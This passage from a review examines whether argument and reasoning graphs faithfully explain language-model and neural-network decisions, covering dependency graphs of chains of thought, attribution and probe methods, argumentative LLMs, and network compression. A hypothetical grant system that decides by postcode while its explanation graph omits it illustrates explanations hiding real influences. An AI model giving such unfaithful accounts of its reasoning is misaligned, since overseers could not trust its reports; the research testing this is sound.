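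The participants scored 37.8% on DeepSeek-R1's texts but only 20.9% on Qwen's, which is below chance, so they were not simply guessing. Levy and colleagues used only easy problems and two models, so the exact figures may not carry over to harder reasoning. But the participants had to identify only one link at a time and were given a hint, advantages that an annotator drawing a whole graph doesn't have. A hand-built graph of a chain of thought therefore needs testing as much as a machine-generated one.

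### Replacing sentences and blocking attention

Bogdan and colleagues measured each sentence's effect on the final answer as well as on later sentences. They studied a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 on ten hard mathematics problems, using one correct and one incorrect solution to each, with an average length of 144 sentences. For each sentence, they had the model continue 100 times with the sentence in place and 100 times from just before it, so that the model wrote a replacement. From the second set, they kept only the continuations whose replacement sentence differed in meaning from the original. They then compared the final answers from the two sets.

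The same method gives the edges of a graph. If a later sentence, or one close to it in meaning, appears in 80% of continuations when an earlier sentence is kept and in 30% when it is replaced, the edge from the earlier sentence to the later one has a weight of 0.5. A negative weight means that the earlier sentence made the later one less likely, which a graph of premises alone can't show.

Sentences that set out a plan or reconsidered an earlier step had more influence on the answer than sentences that did calculations. But calculations matter most under an older method, which stops the model after each sentence and forces it to answer. Bogdan and colleagues argue that the calculation is often already inevitable once the model has chosen a plan. The correct option in the question about James also announces a plan. Readers may miss such links partly because they look for facts, which a plan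 doesn't contain.

Replacing part of the reasoning can also miss an idea the model relied on. *Thought Branches* (2025) points out that a model often returns to the same idea a few sentences after someone removes it. The first replacement then appears to have no effect, even though the answer depends on the idea. The paper proposes intervening repeatedly until the idea is absent from the whole text, and counting how many interventions this takes.

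A model draws on earlier words through a mechanism called attention. Bogdan and colleagues also blocked all attention to one sentence at a time and measured how much the model's predictions for each later sentence changed. This isolates direct effects, while replacing a sentence also captures effects that pass through other sentences.

One problem was to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model's solution first gives 20, then proposes a check, gets 19 by another method, identifies the conflict, and explains that the first answer counted a leading zero. The strongest links found by blocking attention ran from proposing the check to identifying the conflict, and from there to the explanation. A careful reader would probably have drawn the same arrows. So a reader's graph can match the model's dependencies at the turning points of a hard problem, even if readers do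 badly on small links in an easy one. But this is one solution, which the researchers chose as an illustration.

Across all 20 solutions, the average rank correlation between the two methods' edge weights was only 0.20. It rose to 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart, where most effects should be direct. Bogdan and colleagues consider these figures substantial, given that the methods measure different kinds of effect and that replacement is noisy. The figures are still too low for either graph to substitute for the other. Blocking attention also puts the model in a situation it never encountered in training, which could distort the results.

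### Attribution graphs

Standard attribution methods estimate how much each earlier word or sentence contributed to the next one. Earlier work applied them to a model's output but kept only the prompt's direct contributions, ignoring influence that reached the answer through the written reasoning. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (Walker and Ewetz, 2025) introduces CAGE, a method that includes both by tracing the prompt's influence along every path to the answer.

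Suppose we estimate that, in the grant system, 90% of the influence on the written step about income comes from the income figure in the application and 10% from the postcode. For the refusal, 50% of the influence comes from that written step, 10% directly from the income figure and 40% directly from the postcode. The total influence of income on the refusal is then 0.10 + 0.50 × 0.90 = 0.55, and that of the postcode is 0.40 + 0.50 × 0.10 = 0.45. The older approach would count only the direct contributions, 0.10 and 0.40, so the postcode would look four times as important as income.

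Unlike a graph of the text alone, this one can include an influence that the model never mentions. However, CAGE sets negative contributions to zero because they make the totals unstable. If the absence of a dependant had made refusal more likely, and a registered dependant had made it less likely, only the first influence could appear. The method also scales the influences on each sentence to add up to 1, so the graph can't show how much the earlier text mattered overall. Walker and Ewetz describe it as an abstraction, not a direct reading of the model's internal computation.

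In the reported tests across several Llama and Qwen models, CAGE made attributions to the prompt more faithful than methods that ignore the intermediate steps, with average gains of up to 40%. This comparison doesn't establish how faithful the graph is in absolute terms. It also concerns the total influence assigned to parts of the prompt, which a deletion test can check. A graph could get these totals right while sending the influence through the wrong written step, so its inner edges need separate tests, such as replacing the sentences they connect.

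### Reading a graph from the model's activations

Researchers can also look for a graph in the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. A *probe* is a small program trained to predict some property from these numbers. In *LLMs Think with DAGs*, Zhong, He and colleagues (2026) trained probes to recover the structure of logical proofs. A DAG (directed acyclic graph) is a graph whose arrows never form a loop.

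Most of the reasoning problems come from ProofWriter, where each problem has a list of facts and rules, a statement to judge, and a proof. The researchers turned each proof into a graph. They then gave the model the facts and rules followed by one statement from the proof, and recorded the activations for that statement. From these activations, the probes predicted how far along the proof a statement was, how far apart two statements were, and whether an edge joined them. A program assembled these predictions into a graph and scored it against the original with edge F1.

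In Qwen3-14B, the probes worked best in the middle layers. They did much worse when the model saw the statement without the facts and rules, and they failed almost completely when the researchers shuffled the correct labels. The structure therefore did not come from the probes themselves, or from vocabulary alone. As the model wrote out its reasoning, the recovered graphs became more accurate in runs that ended with the right answer but hardly improved in unsuccessful runs.

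These results are good evidence that the activations contain information about how the statements in a proof fit together, but much weaker evidence that the model reasons by following that structure. The reference graph comes from the collection's own proof, not from the model's solution, so a high edge F1 again measures agreement with a given answer. The model could represent the proof's structure and still reach its conclusion by a shortcut, just as the grant system's activations might record that a high income supports refusal even though the system decides by postcode.

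Zhong and colleagues tried to close this gap by adjusting Qwen3-4B's activations while it was writing, so that the probes' predictions moved closer to the correct graph. Some wrong answers became right, so the information the probes detect can influence what the model writes. But the researchers calculated each adjustment from the correct proof, which includes the conclusion, so the adjustment may have carried some information about the answer as well as the structure. To find out whether the model was already using the graph, they would need to disrupt a single edge in a successful run and see whether only the steps that depend on it change.

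## If a decision is computed from a graph, does the graph explain it?

Developers can move the decision outside the model so that they don't have to find a graph inside it. The model writes an argument graph and scores its arguments, and a fixed formula computes the verdict from that graph alone. The graph therefore explains the verdict in a strong sense, but it doesn't explain why the model wrote those arguments or gave them those scores. This matters because the scores often include the model's own rating of the claim, and that rating accounts for much of the accuracy.

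### From arguments to a verdict

Freedman and colleagues call their systems argumentative large language models, or ArgLLMs. The simplest version has one argument for a claim and one against it, as in the example about Kepler's works. The language model scores each argument on whether it is true and how well it supports or refutes the claim. A deeper version adds one argument for and one against each of those two arguments. The gradual semantics, DF-QuAD, computes the claim's final strength, which must be above 0.5 for the claim to count as true.

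DF-QuAD first combines the strengths of all the supporters into one number, and does the same for the attackers:

F(v₁, …, vₙ) = 1 − (1 − v₁) × … × (1 − vₙ)

A single argument keeps its own strength, and each further one adds less. Supporters at 0.6 and 0.5 combine to 0.8, for example, and a side with no arguments gets 0. If S is the combined support, A the combined attack and b the claim's base score, then:

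strength = b + (1 − b) × (S − A), if S ≥ A

strength = b − b × (A − S), if A > S

In the Kepler example, the supporting argument is stronger than the opposing one by 0.15 (0.85 against 0.70). If the claim starts at a neutral 0.5, its final strength is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.575. But Freedman and colleagues report 0.75, which implies that the claim started at about 0.7, since 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.15 = 0.745. The model had apparently rated the claim as fairly likely before the formula took either argument into account.

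In a deeper graph, the program starts with the arguments furthest from the claim. Suppose the base scores in the grant graph are 0.9 for A2 (no registered dependant), 0.6 for A1 (a dependant would raise the limit), 0.8 for P1 (income above the limit) and 0.5 for P2 (undeclared savings). A2 reduces A1 to 0.06, so A1 lowers P1 only to about 0.75. P1 and P2 together have a combined support of 0.88, which raises the strength of the refusal from a neutral 0.5 to 0.94.

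Nothing in this graph attacks the refusal directly, so the refusal's strength could never fall below 0.5, and even very weak support would be enough to refuse the grant. An ArgLLM can have the same problem because its instructions let the model leave out an argument if it finds none convincing.

### How much does the model's prior opinion matter?

A claim that starts at 0.7 is above the 0.5 threshold. To reverse the verdict, the attackers have to outweigh the supporters by more than 0.286, because 0.7 − 0.7 × 0.286 is about 0.5. If the claim starts at 0.9, the difference must be more than 0.444.

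The choice of semantics also affects how easily arguments can overcome the starting score. *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making* (2026) describes both DF-QuAD and *quadratic energy*, which adds up the strengths on each side and takes the difference, E. Quadratic energy then uses E² / (1 + E²) where DF-QuAD uses the lead itself, so small leads change the score very little. Under quadratic energy, the arguments about Kepler would move the claim only from 0.7 to 0.707, and the attackers would need a lead of more than 0.63 to reverse the verdict.

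Freedman and colleagues tested two versions of their system, one in which every claim starts at 0.5 and one in which the model rates the claim. They used 500 claims from each of three datasets, half of them true. TruthfulClaim covers common misconceptions, StrategyClaim requires several steps of reasoning, and MedClaim comes from medical exams. Averaging their published accuracies over the seven main models gives:

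| Method | TruthfulClaim | StrategyClaim | MedClaim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct true-or-false question | 72.4% | 66.4% | 60.4% |
| Chain of thought | 74.3% | 67.7% | 62.3% |
| Model's rating of the claim, no arguments | 72.4% | 65.4% | 59.1% |
| Two arguments, neutral start | 66.6% | 59.6% | 55.1% |
| Two arguments, model's rating as start | 73.6% | 66.1% | 58.1% |

Freedman and colleagues describe ArgLLMs as comparable to chain of thought. When the model rates the claim to set its starting score, chain of thought is about four points ahead on MedClaim, but the description is fair for the other two datasets. When the claim starts with a neutral score, the graphs do clearly worse than asking the model directly on all three datasets.

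Comparing the third and last rows best shows what the arguments contribute, because the model rates the claim in both and the requests are worded almost identically. Adding the arguments raised accuracy by about one point on the first two datasets and lowered it by one on MedClaim. In an earlier pilot of nine prompt combinations, the effect ranged from −0.5 to +2.5 points, and the researchers used the most successful combination in the main experiments.

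So the arguments made the verdicts only slightly more accurate than the model's prior opinion. They may still have changed many verdicts, if they introduced about as many mistakes as they corrected. Researchers could find out by deleting all the arguments from each graph and counting how many verdicts change.

A neutral start doesn't completely remove the model's prior opinion either. The model scores whether each argument is true, so a model that would rate a claim as false will probably give low scores to the arguments that support it.

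Ng, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *MArgE*, found an even larger effect. In their system, three small open models write arguments, a program merges them into one graph, and GPT-4o mini scores them. The researchers again compared a neutral start with a version in which the scorer also rates the claim. These are the best results for each version:

| Method | TruthfulClaim | StrategyClaim | MedClaim |
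|---|---|---|---|
| MArgE, neutral start | 71.5% | 69.5% | 58.0% |
| GPT-4o mini alone | 80.2% | 79.4% | 76.0% |
| MArgE, scorer also rates the claim | 83.7% | 80.4% | 73.3% |

Rating the claim raised accuracy by 13.3 points on average, while the other choices in the ablation changed it by little more than one point. Ng and colleagues say that MArgE outperforms GPT-4o mini on two datasets without directly asking it for an answer. But that version asks GPT-4o mini to rate the claim on a five-step scale from true to false, which is very close to asking for an answer. The smaller models' arguments may well have helped on those two datasets, but most of MArgE's advantage over its neutral version comes from the scorer's rating of the claim.

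### What does faithfulness by construction establish?

The argument for calling these graphs faithful is that the decision is computed from the graph alone, whereas a language model isn't guaranteed to follow its chain of thought when it answers. The formula always gives the same result for the same graph, so anyone can repeat the calculation and see how much each argument contributed. Freedman and colleagues compare this to a decision tree, whose rules explain its output because the program follows them.

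This argument is sound, but it applies to the whole system's verdict, not to the model inside it. In the Kepler example, the model (Mistral's Mixtral) answered "false" both when asked directly and after a chain of thought. The graph gives "true", so it can't explain the direct answer. The graph doesn't reveal a settled belief either, because the model's answers were inconsistent, and it apparently rated the claim about 70% likely when asked for a number.

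Hidden influences can also enter through the scores. Suppose an ArgLLM handles the grants, and refusal always starts at a strength of 0.5. The model writes P1 as the argument for refusal and the applicant's high rent as the argument against, which it always scores at 0.5. For applicants from one postcode, it scores P1 at 0.8, so the refusal has a strength of 0.65. For applicants with the same income from another postcode, it scores P1 at 0.3, so the strength is 0.40 and the office approves the grant, but neither graph mentions the postcode.

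A counterfactual test that changes only the postcode and has the model write and score the arguments again would expose this influence. Freedman and colleagues measure accuracy on true and false claims, which can't show whether such influences exist.

Another solution is to have people approve everything that goes into the graph. *ABDA-NL* (Bowers, Caminada and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that does this for cases such as *Popov v. Hayashi*, an American lawsuit over a baseball. A user describes a fact or rule in plain English, and a language model translates it into a formal statement. The program checks the statement's form and shows it to the user, who decides whether to add it. A fixed engine then works out which conclusions stand. The reader knows where each premise came from, but a user who approves proposals without reading them loses most of that benefit.

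### Are the base scores reliable?

There is little direct evidence that a score such as 0.85 measures the strength of an argument. *Evaluating Uncertainty Quantification Methods in Argumentative Large Language Models* (Zhou, Dejl and colleagues, 2025) compared several ways of obtaining the scores by how accurately the resulting ArgLLM verified claims. In that comparison, simply asking the model for a score worked better than considerably more complex methods.

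This is a reasonable way to choose a method, but it is a weak test of individual scores. With a neutral start and one argument on each side, scores of 0.85 and 0.70 give the same verdict as scores of 0.2 and 0.1. A model could therefore be far off on every score and still get every verdict right. Freedman and colleagues prefer this indirect test because people would probably disagree widely about how strong an argument is.

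That disagreement makes comparison with people difficult, but the comparison is still useful. *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* (2026) has models choose the better of two arguments, then compares their choices with human judgments of the arguments' logic, rhetoric and contribution to the debate. It also repeats the process three times to check whether each model's choices are consistent. An ArgLLM's scores should at least be consistent from one run to the next, since a change in a score can reverse a close verdict.

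*ARGORA* (2026), which describes another system that computes decisions from argument graphs, warns that extreme base scores can make the result insensitive to support and attack. Inflated scores also make it hard to tell strong arguments from weak ones. The system therefore excludes scores of exactly 0 and 1, and averages separate ratings for relevance, evidence and logic.

*Contestable Agents for Data Governance* (2026) describes its argument strengths as scores for comparing arguments, not as calibrated probabilities. In its system, an argument with no supporters or attackers ends up with a strength between 0.50 and 0.73, even if its base score was 0. Readers therefore can't interpret a strength of 0.6 without knowing which formula produced it.

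In that system, as in Freedman and colleagues' ArgLLMs, the same agent also writes and scores the arguments. Ng and colleagues use a separate scorer partly to reduce systematic bias, and in one of their examples it gives two dubious arguments a score of only 0.05. But the scores still reflect that scorer's own judgments, as the effect of letting GPT-4o mini rate the claim shows.

Developers can also train the model that assigns the scores. *Neurosymbolic Learning for Inference-Time Argumentation* (2026) trains one model to write arguments and another to score them, using the graph's verdict as part of the training signal. This may well make the verdicts more accurate, but it could also teach the models to produce whatever arguments and scores lead to the right label, which wouldn't make an individual score any easier to trust.

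### Correcting the graph

A user can correct a score without knowing why the model chose it. Freedman and colleagues prove that the direction of such a correction's effect is predictable under DF-QuAD. They call an argument "pro" if the path from it to the claim contains an even number of attacks, and "con" if the number is odd. In the grant graph, A2 reaches the refusal through two attacks, so it is a pro argument. Adding a pro argument or raising its score never weakens the claim, and adding a con argument or raising its score never strengthens it.

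The guarantee allows corrections that have no effect. If one supporter has a strength of 1, the combined support is already 1, and adding another has no effect. Freedman and colleagues report that quadratic energy satisfies a stricter version, in which the claim's strength has to change. Even then, the change may be too small to reverse the verdict, especially if the claim started far from 0.5.

In an example from Freedman and colleagues, Mixtral's graph wrongly labelled a claim false because of an attacking argument with a score of 0.9. If a user noticed that the argument was fallacious and lowered its score to 0.5, the verdict changed to true. But the formula would respond just as predictably if a user lowered the score of a good argument. How well people can find the real mistakes remains open, and Freedman and colleagues leave tests with human users to future work.

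*Contestable Agents for Data Governance* allows different corrections. A reviewer can reject an argument, which removes it from the calculation but keeps it in the record. A reviewer can also add an argument, which always gets an initial score of 0.85, whether it is a guess or a documented fact.

*Contestability in Quantitative Argumentation* (Yin, Potyka and colleagues, 2025) weights each edge by how relevant one argument is to another. A user chooses how strong a conclusion should be, and an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights until the conclusion reaches that strength. This worked well on artificial graphs. The method makes sense for film recommendations, where the weights represent a viewer's tastes, but it would be dangerous for the grant office. An official could choose the verdict first and have the algorithm find weights that produce it, and the resulting graph would still be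 faithful by construction.

### One graph for many patients

An ArgLLM builds a new graph for every claim, so correcting one graph has no effect on the next. The same is true of ArgRAG, which Dejl and colleagues describe as building a graph from documents it retrieves about a claim. They designed ArgEval to make corrections last by building each treatment's general graph once and reusing it for every patient. For a new case, the language model only extracts facts such as age and tumour location. A program then removes the arguments that don't apply, and DF-QuAD computes how strongly to recommend the treatment.

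This design also prevents one kind of hidden influence. In a grant system built this way, P1 would have a single score for all applicants, so the model couldn't lower it for those from a favoured postcode. The postcode could still affect the decision if it changed how the model extracted the other facts.

Dejl and colleagues tested ArgEval on nine treatments for glioblastoma, with graphs built from four guidelines. They created 360 short patient descriptions by combining four ages, three results of a genetic test, five levels of everyday functioning, three tumour locations and two sexes. For each patient, they labelled each treatment as recommended, maybe recommended or not recommended, using rules that an oncologist helped to develop and then reviewed. This gave 3,240 labels. Sex was supposed to make no difference, so comparing otherwise identical men and women would test for a hidden influence.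 However, the published results give only overall scores.

The best version of ArgEval, which used a Qwen3 model, matched 88.2% of the labels. The same model matched 86.3% when it rated each treatment directly, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b matched 87.8%. But ArgEval's 16 versions varied widely, and the worst matched only 44.3%. A mistake in a general graph affects every patient the graph applies to, so small differences in how the model builds the graphs can have large effects.

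Unlike in the ArgLLM experiments, a neutral start in ArgEval was better than the model's own rating in all eight comparisons, with an average match of 80.7% against 65.5%. This is probably because ArgEval's model rates a treatment in general, without any information about the patient, and a treatment that is excellent for most people can be wrong for an 85-year-old.

The scoring may exaggerate this difference. "Recommended" matches a score from 0.5 to 1, "maybe recommended" from 0.25 to 0.75, and "not recommended" from 0 to 0.5. If the endpoints count, a score of exactly 0.5 matches every label, and a treatment to which no argument applies keeps that score under a neutral start. A separate measure of only how well the system ranks the treatments also favoured the neutral start, but only in six of eight comparisons.

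To test the effect of corrections, the researchers chose a version with a moderate score of 80.1% and examined its recommendations for one patient. It had ranked two unsuitable treatments too highly. For a stronger course of radiotherapy, they slightly raised the scores of the attacking arguments and lowered those of the supporting ones. For surgery, the graph already contained the right objections, but the model had not applied them to a tumour in the thalamus, deep in the brain, so the researchers clarified the descriptions of the facts it had to extract.

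After these two changes, the system matched 87.8% of the labels, about 250 more than before. This is good evidence that one correction can improve many decisions, which an ArgLLM's corrections can't do. However, the patients are all combinations of the same few facts, and a third of them have a tumour in the thalamus. The researchers also measured the improvement on the collection that contained the patient they had corrected, not on new cases. The corrected system beat gpt-oss-20b's direct ratings by only about three labels out of 3,240.

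### Executing the graph to get the answer

The same approach works for arithmetic and logic. *Structural Chain-of-Thought* (Senatorov, Vafin and colleagues, 2026) trained four small language models to write computational graphs, whose nodes are numbers and operations instead of arguments. A program executes the graph, and the value of the last node is the answer.

A graph like this can be faithful by construction and still explain nothing. A model that already had the answer, 42, could write a graph that adds 42 and 0. The researchers tried to prevent this by requiring the last node in their training graphs to be an operation, but that rule alone wouldn't exclude 42 + 0. They also rewarded models for matching the intermediate values in a reference graph.

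To test whether the models relied on their graphs, Senatorov and colleagues had them write a graph and then state an answer themselves. They measured the gap in accuracy between the executed and the stated answers. They also edited the graph and asked for a new answer. A model passed this test only if its stated answer matched the graph both before and after the edit. The table gives averages over the four models, first after training on example graphs and then after further reinforcement learning:

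| Dataset | Accuracy gap in points, before / after | Passed the edit test, before / after |
|---|---|---|
| iGSM (generated arithmetic problems) | 1.0 / 0.2 | 44.0% / 48.2% |
| MATH | 1.7 / 0.4 | 21.4% / 40.2% |
| ProofWriter (true or false) | 11.8 / 3.5 | 49.4% / 52.4% |
| GSM8k+ (altered arithmetic) | 28.4 / 31.9 | 0% / 0% |

The smaller gaps are weak evidence, because the reinforcement learning rewarded models for stating the same answer that their graph produced. The edit test is more convincing. On iGSM and MATH, a model would rarely match an edited graph by luck, so the results suggest that the models often use their graphs, though they failed the test more than half the time. On ProofWriter, a model that guessed would pass about a quarter of the time, so the 52.4% pass rate is less impressive than it looks.

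For GSM8k+, the researchers took ordinary word problems and changed the meaning of the arithmetic symbols, so that "+" might mean "add the two numbers and subtract 2". Executing the graphs of one model, Qwen3-4B, gave the right answer 44.3% of the time, but the model's stated answers were right only 0.2% of the time. Its stated answers matched the answers to the original problems 42.0% of the time. Senatorov and colleagues conclude that the model had memorised those answers and did not use its graph.

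The model could also have read its graph and calculated with the ordinary meanings of the symbols. The altered problems keep the structure of the originals, so this would produce the same answers and would explain why 42.0% is so close to 44.3%. The edit test counts only answers that follow the new meanings, so a score of zero fits both explanations. Checking whether the stated answers follow the edited graphs under ordinary arithmetic would help distinguish them.

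Requiring a graph also affects accuracy. After reinforcement learning, the executed graphs were right 59% of the time on iGSM, compared with 32% for similarly trained models that reasoned in free text. On MATH, graphs were right 19% of the time and free text 61%. The researchers attribute the MATH result partly to memorised solutions, since the problems probably appeared in the models' original training data. They acknowledge that the format suits only problems that break into explicit steps.

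## Can a trained neural network be rewritten as an argument graph?

Researchers can rewrite a simple neural network exactly as an argument graph. The graph shows every influence on the network's output, including any that would be hidden in an ArgLLM's scores. But it has one argument for each neuron, and most of these arguments don't represent anything a reader could name. Researchers have made such graphs smaller and attached meanings to their nodes, but each change makes it less certain that the graph still shows how the network computes its output.

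### One neuron as one argument

The translation by Potyka covers multilayer perceptrons, which are networks of units called neurons arranged in layers. Each neuron passes a number, its activation, to the neurons in the next layer. The receiving neuron multiplies each incoming activation by the weight of the connection, adds up the results and its own bias, and squeezes the total into a number between 0 and 1:

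z = bias + sum of (weight × incoming activation)

activation = 1 / (1 + e^−z)

Potyka treats each neuron as an argument and its activation as the argument's final strength. A connection with a positive weight is a support, and one with a negative weight is an attack. The base score is the activation the neuron would have with no input, 1 / (1 + e^−bias).

For example, a neuron with a bias of 0 has a base score of 0.5. If it has a supporter of strength 0.8 with a weight of 2 and an attacker of strength 0.6 with a weight of −1, then z is 1.6 − 0.6 = 1.0, and its strength is about 0.73. The network computes the same sum, so this strength is the neuron's activation, not an estimate of it. Repeating the calculation layer by layer gives the network's output.

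The formula also works well as a gradual semantics. Potyka checked 14 properties that a gradual semantics should have, for example that a new attacker never strengthens an argument. The formula has all of them, with one exception for base scores of exactly 0 or 1. DF-QuAD does slightly worse, because an argument with one supporter and one attacker at full strength stays at its base score no matter what else supports or attacks it.

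### Why an exact graph explains little

A network with 30 inputs and five hidden layers of 500 neurons each (the layers between input and output) becomes a graph of about 2,500 arguments and just over a million edges, which is too large for anyone to read.

The input nodes have names, such as "income", but the translation attaches no statement to a hidden neuron, which is a number that proved useful in training. Its base score doesn't represent anyone's initial view of an argument either, because, as Kim and Lee (2025) point out in *ILLC*, a network starts training from random weights.

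Even when the signs of the edges are all correct, they may not show whether an input counts for or against the output. Suppose that in a grant network, income supports two hidden neurons, one of which supports refusal while the other attacks it. Whether a high income counts for or against the applicant depends on the weights along both routes, and a real network has millions of routes. By contrast, each argument in an ArgLLM's tree-shaped graph has only one route to the claim.

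### Merging neurons that behave alike

In *SpArX*, Ayoobi, Potyka and Toni (2023) shrink the network before translating it. They run it on a dataset, group the neurons in each layer whose activations are similar across the examples, and replace each group with a single neuron. The new neuron's bias is the average of the group's biases. To get the weight between two new neurons, they average each original sending neuron's weights to the receiving group, then add up those averages. They then use Potyka's translation to turn the smaller network into a graph.

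The smaller network only approximates the original, so the method comes with two measures of the error:

input-output unfaithfulness = sum of (original output − compressed output)²

structural unfaithfulness = sum of (neuron's activation − its group's activation)²

The first sum runs over all examples and outputs, and the second over all examples and all neurons after the input layer. Lower is better for both. A local version explains one decision instead of the whole network. It gives more weight to examples that resemble the case being explained, and recalculates the connections to suit them.

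The second measure is the more important contribution. The *SpArX* paper argues that an explanation can match a network's input-output behaviour without being faithful to its mechanics. A compressed network that reached the right outputs by quite different steps would score 0 on the first measure, but the second would detect the difference.

However, neither measure takes edges into account. Suppose two hidden neurons in the grant network always have the same activation. One supports refusal with a weight of 1.5 and the other attacks it with a weight of −0.5. Merging them gives one neuron that supports refusal with a weight of 1.0. Both measures are 0, but the graph no longer contains the attack. This is harmless as long as the two activations are equal, but neurons in a group are usually only similar. If an applicant's form gives them activations of 0.9 and 0.5, their true contribution to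 refusal is 1.35 − 0.25 = 1.10, while a merged neuron with an activation of 0.7 contributes 0.70. The structural measure rises by only 0.08 for this applicant, and the graph does not show that anything counted against refusal.

The original experiments compressed networks of up to five hidden layers of 500 neurons, at ratios from 0.2 to 0.8. Kim and Lee tested networks of up to 20 layers on a dataset of 569 breast tumours. They report that, for the original method at 80% compression, input-output unfaithfulness fell from 0.1811 with five layers of 100 neurons to 0.0014 with five layers of 500. Structural unfaithfulness fell proportionally much less, from 1.47 to 0.33. Wide networks probably have more neurons that duplicate one another, so merging them reduces faithfulness less.

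Kim and Lee also changed the procedure to compress one layer at a time. After compressing a layer, they run the data through the result and use the new activations to group the neurons in the next layer. The original method groups the neurons in every layer by their activations in the uncompressed network, so errors from early layers build up in later ones.

This improved input-output faithfulness more than structural faithfulness. For 20 layers of 100 neurons, input-output unfaithfulness fell from 0.0131 to 0.0104, a reduction of about 21% (Kim and Lee call it a 26% improvement). For local explanations, it fell from 0.0079 to 0.0044, a reduction of about 44% (they call it 79%). Global structural unfaithfulness fell by between 0.2% and 9%, depending on the size of the network, while local structural unfaithfulness rose very slightly in two of nine comparisons. With one dataset and a single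 value for each network, the smallest of these differences could easily be noise.

Compression at this level doesn't make a large network readable anyway. Removing 80% of the neurons from a network with five hidden layers of 500 neurons each leaves 500 hidden arguments and more than 40,000 edges. Kim and Lee measure a graph's "cognitive complexity" by multiplying together the number of neurons left in each hidden layer, which also gives the number of routes from any one input to any one output. For this network, the result is 100⁵, or ten billion.

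### Which parts of the graph survive?

Peacock, Mansi and colleagues, in *On the Impact of Sparsification on Quantitative Argumentative Explanations in Neural Networks*, tested the edges directly. They scored each argument by how sensitive the output is to its base score, and each edge by its Shapley value, the average change in the output from adding that edge to different sets of other edges. They did this before and after compression, averaging the original scores within each group so that the two lists had the same length. The table gives the share of the ten highest-scoring arguments, and then of the ten highest-scoring edges, that stayed in the top ten:

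| Dataset | 20% compression | 40% | 60% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris (flower species) | 58% / 28% | 61% / 32% | 67% / 40% | 73% / 39% |
| Diabetes | 82% / 25% | 75% / 30% | 67% / 40% | 59% / 49% |
| Cancer | 78% / 27% | 68% / 23% | 67% / 27% | 60% / 28% |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 88% / 31% | 79% / 42% | 69% / 52% | 60% / 62% |

Mild compression preserves most of the most influential arguments but loses most of the most influential edges. On three of the datasets, more of these edges seem to survive at higher compression, but probably because fewer edges remain in total, so two lists of ten edges overlap more by chance.

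This is a problem for a method meant to show what supports and attacks what, though the comparison is somewhat biased against edges. Shapley values are slow to compute, so Peacock and colleagues tested edges only in networks with 2 to 10 neurons per layer, compared with 10 to 100 for arguments, and networks that small have little redundancy. The researchers also averaged the scores of merged edges, while the compression method adds up the weights from the sending neurons. If a merged edge replaces 20 weak ones, averaging makes it look unimportant even when their combined effect is large. They suggest trying a weighting closer to the original method's.

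Two other results from Peacock and colleagues are hard to reconcile. The edges' positions in the ranking shifted by about 30% on average, even at 20% compression. If that means 30% of the list's length, it is close to the average shift of one third expected between two unrelated rankings. Yet the rank correlation between the same scores was mostly around 0.8. They attribute the apparent contradiction to the correlation not considering individual scores. That doesn't explain it, because a rank correlation is calculated from individual ranks, but a large number of tied scores might.

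### Graphs of a single prediction

*Deep Argumentative Explanations* (Albini, Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues, 2020) describes an older approach that chooses a few layers of a network, draws a graph of how they influenced one prediction, and shows the user only the graph's strongest parts. This approach does not try to reproduce the network's calculation.

The network in their main example sorts news articles into four topics. It reads up to 150 words, and its 20 filters each detect a particular pattern in two to four neighbouring words. To build the graph, the researchers use layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which divides the output backwards among the neurons that contributed to it. Positive shares become supports and negative shares become attacks. A word that influences two filters appears as two arguments, which keeps the graph a tree and avoids mixed routes. *LRP-based argumentative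 explanations for neural networks* (Sukpanichnant, Rago and colleagues) also takes argument strengths from LRP. Graphs of this kind can be no more faithful than the method that supplies the strengths.

One news graph had 73 arguments, but the user sees only the three strongest supporters and attackers. A filter has no name, so the researchers represent it with a word cloud of the phrases from the training articles that activate it most. This gives the hidden nodes a meaning, but it also adds a claim that could be wrong, since a filter may also respond to phrases that the cloud leaves out.

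Albini and colleagues built two other versions. The first explains VGG16, an image classifier, and keeps only the pixels, the 512 filters of the last convolutional layer and the predicted class. It leaves out attacks, but one graph still had 1,472,224 arguments. The user sees eight of the filters. The second explains a small network with eight hidden neurons, trained on the COMPAS data. It marks some supports as "critical", meaning that the receiving neuron would switch off without them. The published formula can get this wrong because it compares a connection's contribution with the neuron's activation, which a function has already reduced to below 1. If a neuron's inputs add up to 3, its activation is about 0.995. A connection that contributes 1 then counts as critical, although the neuron's activation would still be about 0.96 without it.

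The researchers also proposed a test called "deep-fidelity". If two inputs are similar, and the network processes them similarly to reach similar outputs, their graphs should be similar too. Activations in the middle of the network differed by 19% to 41% on average between pairs with similar inputs and outputs, so comparing only inputs and outputs isn't enough. When the researchers kept only the pairs with similar activations, the average difference between the graphs' strengths fell by 32% to 56%.

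A graph could pass this test and still be wrong, because the strengths are calculated from the activations, and similar activations will tend to produce similar strengths under almost any formula. Swapping every support with an attack would leave the result unchanged. A stronger test would be to switch off a filter that the graph shows as an important supporter and see whether the prediction weakens.

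### What people made of the graphs

Albini and colleagues also tested the news graphs on 72 people recruited online, nearly all without experience in language processing. The participants had to answer questions about the parts of a graph:

| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Match a filter's word cloud to a news topic | Over 97% chose a topic that the filter strongly supported |
| Pick the phrase, out of four, that fits a word cloud | 65.5% correct |
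| Match a phrase from an article to a topic | Over 96% chose a topic that the phrase strongly supported |
| Pick which of two words fits a word cloud better | 85% chose the supporting word over the attacking one |
| Predict the topic from only the strongest supporter and attacker | Correct in over 80% of cases |

People could clearly read these graphs. The last task is an easy form of forward simulation, since a word cloud full of sports phrases makes the answer fairly obvious.

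The participants then compared the graphs with LIME and SHAP, two popular methods that score how much each input raised or lowered a prediction. They rated the graphs as giving more insight into the network than either method. They also trusted the graphs more than SHAP, but not significantly more than LIME.

All of this concerns plausibility, not faithfulness. The researchers also used only predictions made with more than 95% confidence. They reasoned that if an explanation of a less certain prediction looked odd, nobody could tell whether the problem lay in the explanation or the network. This restriction makes the results easier to interpret, but it excludes many of the borderline decisions that people would most want explained.

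### Larger networks and transformers

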